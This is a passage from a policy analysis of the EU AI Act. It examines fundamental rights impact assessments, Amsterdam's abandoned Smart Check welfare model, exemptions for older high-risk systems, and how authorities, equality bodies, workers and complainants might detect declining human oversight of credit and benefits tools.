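A fixed date makes the assessment due even if the legal department has moved on and nobody suspects a change. But it doesn't set a benchmark, so a platform can copy last year's text and change the year, or compare itself only with its previous report.

The other objection is cost. A yearly assessment would burden a town with a single screening tool far more than a company with 45 million users. The town could instead check only its description of human oversight each year, using review times and a sample of re-reviewed claims, and redo the whole assessment every three years. Gill-Pedro argues that AI providers cannot use the EU's internal market or fundamental rights rules to challenge public authorities' decisions to go further than Article 27, so a city that wanted fixed dates could adopt them now.

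### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam put far more effort into assessing a system before launch than Article 27 would require. In 2025, MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project, for which the city had given them unusual access.

Smart Check was a model for screening welfare applicants. Until then, caseworkers had decided which applications looked doubtful enough to pass to an investigator. The city hoped the model would select them more accurately and fairly, so that fewer people would face a needless investigation. The city knew the risks because the childcare benefits scandal was still recent.

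The developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and limited it to 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. They left out nationality, gender and age, and looked for other characteristics that might stand in for them. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The city also consulted outside experts and presented the plan to its Participation Council, which represents people on benefits and opposed the plan.

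The developers then tested for bias by comparing how often the model wrongly flagged people in different groups. It wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, even though it had no data on their nationality. To correct this, the developers gave some training cases more weight, and the gap largely disappeared in new tests. On paper, the city had identified a specific risk to a specific group and dealt with it.

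In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications for three months. The results differed from the tests in several ways:

- The model flagged more applications for investigation than the caseworkers did, when the aim had been to reduce the number.
- It was no better than the caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved one.
- It was biased again, but now it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

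The reversal may have come partly from the training data, because the people a city investigated in the past may not resemble everyone who applies. Chance could also have contributed, because three months of applications included fairly few people from each group. Either way, the city no longer had reason to believe that the model was fairer or more accurate than its staff, and the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project in November 2023.

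Had Article 27 applied, Amsterdam would have needed an assessment before the pilot, because the pilot used the system on real people. The entry under "specific risks of harm" would probably have described bias against migrants, with the reweighted data as the remedy. Although careful and honest, that entry would have been out of date within three months. The city found this out because it kept measuring after launch, compared the model with its caseworkers, and had stated in advance what the model was supposed to achieve. None of these steps is among the six elements the assessment must contain. Once the city knew, Article 27(2) would have obliged it to correct the entry. The city itself decided to stop, although the duty to suspend might have led to the same result.

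The pilot was much too short to show how oversight changes over time. Investigators still examined the flagged applications, but they were new to the model and knew the city was watching the results. In a third year, with the pilot team gone, a bias that moved from one group to another could have lasted a long time. To detect it, the city would have had to keep calculating wrongful flags by group, which Article 27 does not require.

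The assessment also has no place for the kind of objection the Participation Council raised. The council's members questioned whether the city should use a model to screen welfare applicants at all, and a better bias test could not have answered that. Parliament's version of the duty came a little closer to addressing the question, because it barred deployers from using systems whose risks they could not mitigate.

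### How organisations assess rights in practice

Few organisations work as Amsterdam did. None of the providers or deployers FRA interviewed for its report assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked at data protection, technical performance and legal or business risk, and some also looked at discrimination. The report is based on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, held between summer 2024 and early 2025, and covers systems used in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits.

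Interviewees often overlooked the right most directly at stake. Nobody interviewed about education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. One school wrote to parents that the AI's analysis of their children's reading was "completely objective". An organisation that used AI in asylum cases said its respect for the right to asylum was an unspoken premise.

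The interviews show how much guidance deployers will need from the template. They took place before Article 27 applied and before there was a template, so they don't show that deployers will do the assessments badly. The sample was also small and hand-picked, so it can't establish how common these habits are, though FRA found a similar focus on data protection and technical matters in 2020.

When FRA asked organisations how they reduce risks to people's rights, their answers relied heavily on human oversight, which FRA warns cannot be the only solution. If most assessments name a human reviewer as the remedy for most risks, those risks will grow as the reviewer's attention fades, and the entries under several elements will become inaccurate at the same time.

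The other finding is that knowledge didn't always lead to action or get back to the people who needed it. An employer measured bias by gender and age and became more aware of it, but changed no process or policy. One deployer used AI to find security-related information in asylum hearings and passed its reports to the security authorities, but never heard what came of them. It called this "a one-way ticket". Such a deployer could hardly tell whether its estimate of the risks was still right. By contrast, a company that makes employment software met every quarter to review the assumptions behind its test data. It had no formal risk management system and did not call the meetings one, but they were more regular than any review Article 27 guarantees.

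The Netherlands has more experience with structured assessment. In 2021 researchers at Utrecht University developed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) for the Dutch interior ministry. Officials, technicians and lawyers work through questions about why they want the algorithm, what data and methods it uses, and how staff will act on its output. Finally, they consider which rights it may affect and whether the interference is justified. The questions on use cover people's role in the decisions and how the organisation will evaluate the algorithm later, so FRAIA deals with the period after launch more explicitly than Article 27 does.

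Muis, Straatman and Kamphorst (2024), also at Utrecht, reported on 15 trials of the method in Dutch public bodies. Participants valued it mainly as a structured conversation between people who seldom discuss an algorithm together, and found it time-consuming. These are participants' impressions, and the trials did not compare the assessed algorithms with unassessed ones, so they can't show that anyone's rights were better protected. The time involved is also a reason to doubt that organisations will repeat the exercise unless they have to. One expert told FRA that their company had developed a simpler version of the Dutch approach. This version covers about 50 rights, but the group first considers what the system does and where, and can then set aside the rights that are not relevant.

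*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out the building blocks of a model template. The assessor plans the work and establishes the context, identifies and analyses the risks to each right, then chooses measures to reduce them and judges what risk remains. The likelihood of harm depends on how probable it is and how many people are exposed, and its severity depends on how grave the harm is and how much effort it would take to undo. Mantelero treats the process as circular, so what happens while the system is in use informs the next round of assessment.

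*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) adapts the approach for EU-funded researchers and includes a section on participation by the people affected. The note is advice, not official EU guidance. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the researchers rate likelihood and severity for each right on a four-level scale, without numerical scores or averaging across rights.

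The ban on averaging is justified because an average can hide a serious risk to one right. If an assessor scored a benefits system's risk as 1 out of 4 for each of four rights and 4 out of 4 for discrimination, the average would be 1.6, which looks safe. Low risk to the other four rights does not help people who lose their income because of discrimination.

Mantelero's distinction between the original and the remaining risk also shows what a deployer would have to revisit. Suppose the city's system wrongly flags 100 claims a month and caseworkers catch 80 of them, so that 20 households lose a payment they are owed. If the caseworkers later catch only 40, that number rises to 60. The remaining risk has tripled even though the software, the claimants and the written procedure have not changed, and the assessment's entry on specific harms is out of date. If someone has counted the affected households,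 an authority could then argue that fading oversight falls within Article 27(2).

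## Systems already in use, authorities, complaints and fines

An authority can hold a deployer to its written assessment only if the AI Act applies to the system. Many high-risk systems already in use will be exempt, and a private company that keeps using one unchanged may never have any of the duties in Article 26. Where the Act does apply, outsiders such as inspectors, equality bodies and the people the deployer makes decisions about could notice that oversight has weakened, but most of them see only one decision at a time.

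### Older systems and later copies of them

Under Article 111(2) in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act, if a high-risk system reached the market before the duties start to apply, the Act applies to its "operators" only if its design changes significantly from that date on. For credit-scoring tools, the date is 2 December 2027. Deployers count as operators, so a bank with an older scoring tool has no duty under Article 26 to assign anyone to oversee it unless the tool's design changes in this way.

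The exemption also covers copies sold later. According to recital 39 of the 2026 amendment, it depends on when the first unit of a given "type and model" went on the market or into service. A vendor that lawfully sells one copy in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same model in 2032. Postponing the duties also gave vendors 16 more months to launch exempt models.

| Credit-scoring or benefits tool | Does Article 26 apply to the deployer? |
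| --- | --- |
| Bank uses a model first sold in 2025, design unchanged | No, and the exemption has no end date |
| Another bank buys the same model in 2031 | No |
| The vendor significantly redesigns the model in 2029 | Yes, for the new design |
| Bank buys a model first sold in 2028 | Yes, from the start |
| City uses a benefits tool first sold in 2025 | Yes, by 2 August 2030 |

The last row follows from a special rule for systems intended for public authorities. Providers and deployers of these systems must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same. Catalonia's prisons were using RisCanvi long before the Act, so they have until that date to assign overseers to it.

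Lawmakers wanted to give providers enough time to comply. This is a fair concern, because a system designed in 2024 may lack the logs or override functions that the Act requires, and the vendor might have to rebuild it. It is a weaker reason to exempt deployers, because a bank can give its loan officers time to read the files however old its software is.

The Act doesn't define "significant change in design". Its original recitals treat the term as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", but the test for that depends partly on what the provider foresaw in its conformity assessment, and many older systems never had one. So it is unclear whether retraining an old scoring model on recent loans would end the exemption. The exemption could therefore encourage a cautious vendor to avoid retraining, and the model could become less accurate as the economy changes, while its users have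 no duty to maintain human checks.

### A bank with a scoring tool from 2025

Suppose the bank with the tired loan officers from the first section uses a tool that first went on sale in 2025 and whose design never changes. The bank handles 12,000 applications a year, and the tool makes a wrong recommendation on 480 of them. The officers check its recommendations a little less each year.

| Year | Catch rate | Errors caught | Wrong decisions sent to customers |
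| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 60% | 288 | 192 |
| 2027 | 50% | 240 | 240 |
| 2028 | 40% | 192 | 288 |
| 2029 | 30% | 144 | 336 |
| 2030 | 20% | 96 | 384 |

Wrong decisions double in four years without the bank breaching Article 26. It could also halve the number of officers and stay exempt, because staffing is not part of the tool's design.

The literacy duty in Article 4 probably still covers the tool, though this is debatable. Article 111(2) expressly preserves only Article 5, the list of prohibited practices, for older systems, so on a literal reading Article 4 does not apply to the bank's use of this tool. But recital 39 describes the exemption as a grace period from the rules for high-risk systems, and Article 4 covers all AI systems. It would also be odd if the bank had to support the AI literacy of staff who draft letters with a chatbot but not of those who review credit scores.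 Even so, Article 4 would help little here, because it requires support for learning and doesn't require anyone to check files.

The GDPR applies in full, and it matters more as the officers check less. If the bank draws strongly on the score, as the lenders in the SCHUFA case did, it needs one of the GDPR's specific justifications for automated decisions and normally has to let applicants contest the result with a person. By 2030 the officers change fewer than 1% of the tool's recommendations. A data protection authority could use that figure against the bank if it learned of it. The officers already changed only 2.4% in 2026, so the low rate might equally mean that the bank relied on the score from the beginning.

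Banking law also still applies, regardless of what the AI Act exempts. A financial supervisor that asks how the bank decides on loans can ask about the officers too.

### What inspectors can see

Suppose another bank buys a tool first sold in 2028, so the Act applies, and its officers' catch rate falls in the same way between 2028 and 2032.

In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a European Parliament briefing, Marcelin (2026) writes that market surveillance authorities can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. The national financial supervisor is normally the authority for a bank's credit scoring. A different authority would probably oversee the bank's hiring software, because hiring isn't directly connected with financial services.

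The Act's more detailed inspection powers cover the product. Providers must give authorities full access to their documentation and training data, and sometimes to the source code. An inspector who used all of these powers would find that the bank's tool was as accurate in 2032 as in 2028, but would have to question the bank to learn about the officers. Article 26(12) requires the bank to cooperate with any action the authority takes in relation to the system.

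A single inspection may reveal that the bank's officers spend two minutes on each file, but not that they used to spend ten. To detect the decline, the inspector needs records from several years or has to inspect again. The bank's list of trained overseers won't reveal it, because the list may stay the same while review times fall.

If ten banks use the same scoring tool, an authority can ask all of them for their override rates and compare them, which no single bank can do from its own records. A fall from 5% to 3% at every bank after an update suggests that the tool has improved. If the rate falls at only one bank, and its customers haven't changed much, its officers have probably become less attentive. The comparison is imperfect, since officers at all ten banks could become less attentive at the same pace. The Act doesn't require authorities to collect these figures.

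### What equality bodies can request

Article 77 lets national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, obtain information or documentation created or maintained under the Act if they need it to do their work. The European Union changed the procedure in 2026, so these bodies now send their requests to the market surveillance authority. That authority must grant access without undue delay and, where necessary, obtain the material from the provider or deployer. The bodies can still question a company directly where other laws give them that power.

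The new route has the advantage that the market surveillance authority learns of the equality body's concerns. But it also makes the equality body dependent on another office, which may be new or short of staff.

An equality body could compare loan refusals for women and men over several years and notice a pattern that applicants, who each know of only one refusal, would miss. But it can obtain only existing records, and the bank may have none showing how many of the system's errors its officers catch. If the documents are insufficient, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of the system. These tests could reveal bias in the system, but not whether officers had stopped correcting it.

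### What workers and applicants learn

Under Article 26(7), employers must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The notice goes to people who "will be subject to" the system, such as staff whose performance it scores. Loan officers who review customers' scores would not normally receive one. Employers have to give the notice only once, before the system is in use, so it cannot reveal a later decline in human oversight.

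It can still be useful if a works council acts on it. The Act lets member states and collective agreements give workers more protection than it does. A council could negotiate a maximum caseload for reviewers, or a yearly figure for the time they spend on each case. The council could see from the figure if reviewing time was falling, and it would have its own reason to ask, because faster reviewing usually means heavier work.

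The officers probably know the most about the decline. Someone who has done the job since 2028 may remember reading whole files. Article 87 extends EU whistleblower protections to people who report infringements of the Act, but an officer who has adapted to each small change may not think there is anything to report.

Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III systems that make decisions about people, or assist in making them, to tell those people that they are subject to the system. A separate rule applies to law enforcement. The notice doesn't have to explain how carefully anyone reviews the output, so an applicant would receive the same notice in 2032 as in 2028 even if reviewers had become less careful. The notice is useful mainly because people who know a system was involved can ask for an explanation or complain.

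### Explanations of single decisions

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on the output of Annex III systems, except those in critical infrastructure. The decision must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. For credit, the GDPR and EU consumer credit law already provide some rights to an explanation.

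An explanation can expose a single bad decision. If a bank writes that it refused a loan because of missed payments, an applicant who never missed one can see the mistake. The applicant can tell much less about how carefully the loan officer reviewed the case. The bank could write "A member of staff considered your score together with your application" whether the officer spent twenty minutes on it or ten seconds.

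Many explanations read together could reveal more than one alone. Nobody has a duty to collect them, but suppose a consumer association gathers 300 letters from the bank over four years. In the early letters, officers mention facts that the score didn't include, such as a new job, while the later ones only repeat the factors behind the score. That would be decent evidence that officers had stopped adding their own judgement, though the bank might only have introduced a standard letter.

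### Complaints and lawsuits

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The complainant does not have to be a victim, so a trade union or consumer association can complain about a general practice. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures. The GDPR gives complainants more rights, because a data protection authority must tell them about the progress and outcome of their complaint, and they can go to court if it does not.

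Individual complaints are unlikely to expose a slow decline. The second bank issues 192 wrong decisions in 2028 and 384 in 2032. Suppose half are wrongful refusals, and one wrongly refused applicant in 50 complains. The authority would receive, on average, about two justified complaints in 2028 and four in 2032. Numbers this small vary a lot by chance, and there is more than a one in four chance that the authority receives no more justified complaints in 2032 than in 2028. Applicants the bank rightly refused will also complain, and the authority can't easily tell the two groups apart.

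The other half of the errors are loans the bank should have refused. Those customers have no reason to complain when they get the money, and they may not connect later trouble with a tired loan officer.

Applicants can also go to court, but the EU has dropped a plan to make that easier. Bauer recounts that in February 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have adjusted court procedure to the difficulty of proving what an AI system did. The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must transpose by 9 December 2026, helps claimants with evidence. But it covers defective products, and a scoring tool that works as well as ever does not become defective just because officers have stopped checking it.

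### How large the fines are

Article 99 sets maximum fines for some breaches and leaves others to the member states.

| Breach by a deployer | Maximum in the Act |
| --- | --- |
| Article 26, the main duties on deployers | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority's request | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Article 4, AI literacy | None; national penalties |
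| Article 27, fundamental rights impact assessment | None; national penalties |
| Article 86, explanations | None; national penalties |

Large companies can be fined up to the higher of the two amounts, and small and medium-sized companies up to the lower one. The 2026 amendment extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore pay up to €60 million for breaching Article 26, and a recruitment firm with a turnover of €4 million could pay up to €120,000.

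National penalties for breaching Articles 4 and 27 must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, but they can consist of warnings or other non-monetary measures, so an insurer that never assessed its health insurance tool might be fined in one country and only warned in another. Member states also decide how far authorities can fine public bodies, so a police force that fails to comply with Article 26 may face no fine.

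Different enforcement rules apply to some AI developers that use their own systems. The AI Office has exclusive power over certain systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. This power covers deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same corporate group. The AI Office can fine these companies up to the €15 million or 3% limit for infringing any applicable provision, including those missing from the list in Article 99. A developer that uses its own tool to rank job applicants could be fined up to that limit for neglecting Article 4, whereas a customer using the same tool would face only national penalties.

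The factors for setting a fine suit the gradual decline of oversight fairly well. Authorities must consider how long an infringement lasted, how many people it affected, whether the company was negligent, and whether it reported the problem itself. A bank that tests its officers, finds a fall in the catch rate and promptly reports and corrects it should be treated more leniently than one that never tests them. This partly offsets a deployer's reason to avoid collecting evidence against itself. But a bank that never tests its officers may never be caught, and the authority must establish a breach, probably of Article 26(2), before it can impose a fine.

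### How ready the authorities are

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many were late. Marcelin found in March 2026 that the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 countries. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, as of 17 June nine member states had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, the body that approves organisations to assess AI systems before sale. Another 12 had made partial progress, and six had designated neither.

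The position seems to have improved over the summer. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) identifies 41 market surveillance authorities across the 27 member states and three neighbouring countries as of 1 September. Only Bulgaria and Iceland still had no defined structure. The counts use different methods, and this one includes authorities that don't yet appear on the Commission's lists, so some of the improvement may reflect better searching.

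*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, gives a far higher number and reports that all member states have notified their authorities. It probably counts the many sectoral bodies that supervise particular products, whereas Cabas Arráiz counts those with a dedicated role under the Act.

These figures count designations, which are little evidence that an authority has inspectors, a budget or any experience of observing how people work with AI. Nearly every member state has now chosen who will enforce the Act, but the figures don't show that 26 of them have working authorities. According to the European Commission's *market surveillance authorities under ai act*, the Commission can take legal action against a country that fails to designate an authority, though this would produce a designation sooner than trained inspectors.

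The authorities will also need the Commission's guidelines on Article 26. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to issue them but sets no deadline, whereas guidelines on overlaps with product-safety law are due by 1 August 2027. The draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only classification. Member states must take the Commission's guidelines into account when they set and apply penalties. If the Commission recommended regular tests of reviewers, a bank that never ran one would find it harder to defend its oversight as adequate.

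### Routine checks or complaints

The text of the Act supports two expectations about how authorities will work. One is that they will supervise routinely. The Act applies the EU's general market surveillance rules to AI, which require authorities to carry out checks on an adequate scale and choose them according to risk. Complaints are only one of the factors they consider. Authorities from several countries can also jointly investigate a category of systems. About two thirds of the countries that Cabas Arráiz mapped have spread enforcement across existing regulators, some of which already visit the companies they supervise. A banking supervisor that examines a lender's credit decisions every year could add questions about loan officers with little extra effort.

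There are also strong reasons to expect supervision to be driven by complaints. An authority must evaluate a system when it has "sufficient reason" to consider that the system presents a risk, and that reason will often come from an incident report, a journalist or a complaint. Apart from police forces and others that search recorded footage for faces, deployers don't have to send authorities regular reports on their use of AI. Routine checks traditionally focus on the product itself, and an inspector can test a scoring tool without meeting anyone who uses it. New authorities with few staff will probably deal with complaints first.

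Enforcement will likely differ by sector. Banks and insurers can expect routine questions, because their supervisors already ask them. A recruitment firm or a mid-sized retailer may never receive a visit unless somebody complains. This difference matters when oversight weakens slowly, because people usually complain about decisions that look wrong to them, and most of the bank's wrong decisions do not look wrong to anyone.

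By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on the authorities' resources and the fines they have issued. The first report is due eight months after the duties begin for Annex III systems, which is too soon to say much about a decline in oversight that takes years. A separate assessment of enforcement, due by 2 August 2031, will have more than three years of practice to examine. It could establish how often authorities inspected deployers without having received a complaint, and whether any authority returned to the same deployer to compare its oversight over time.
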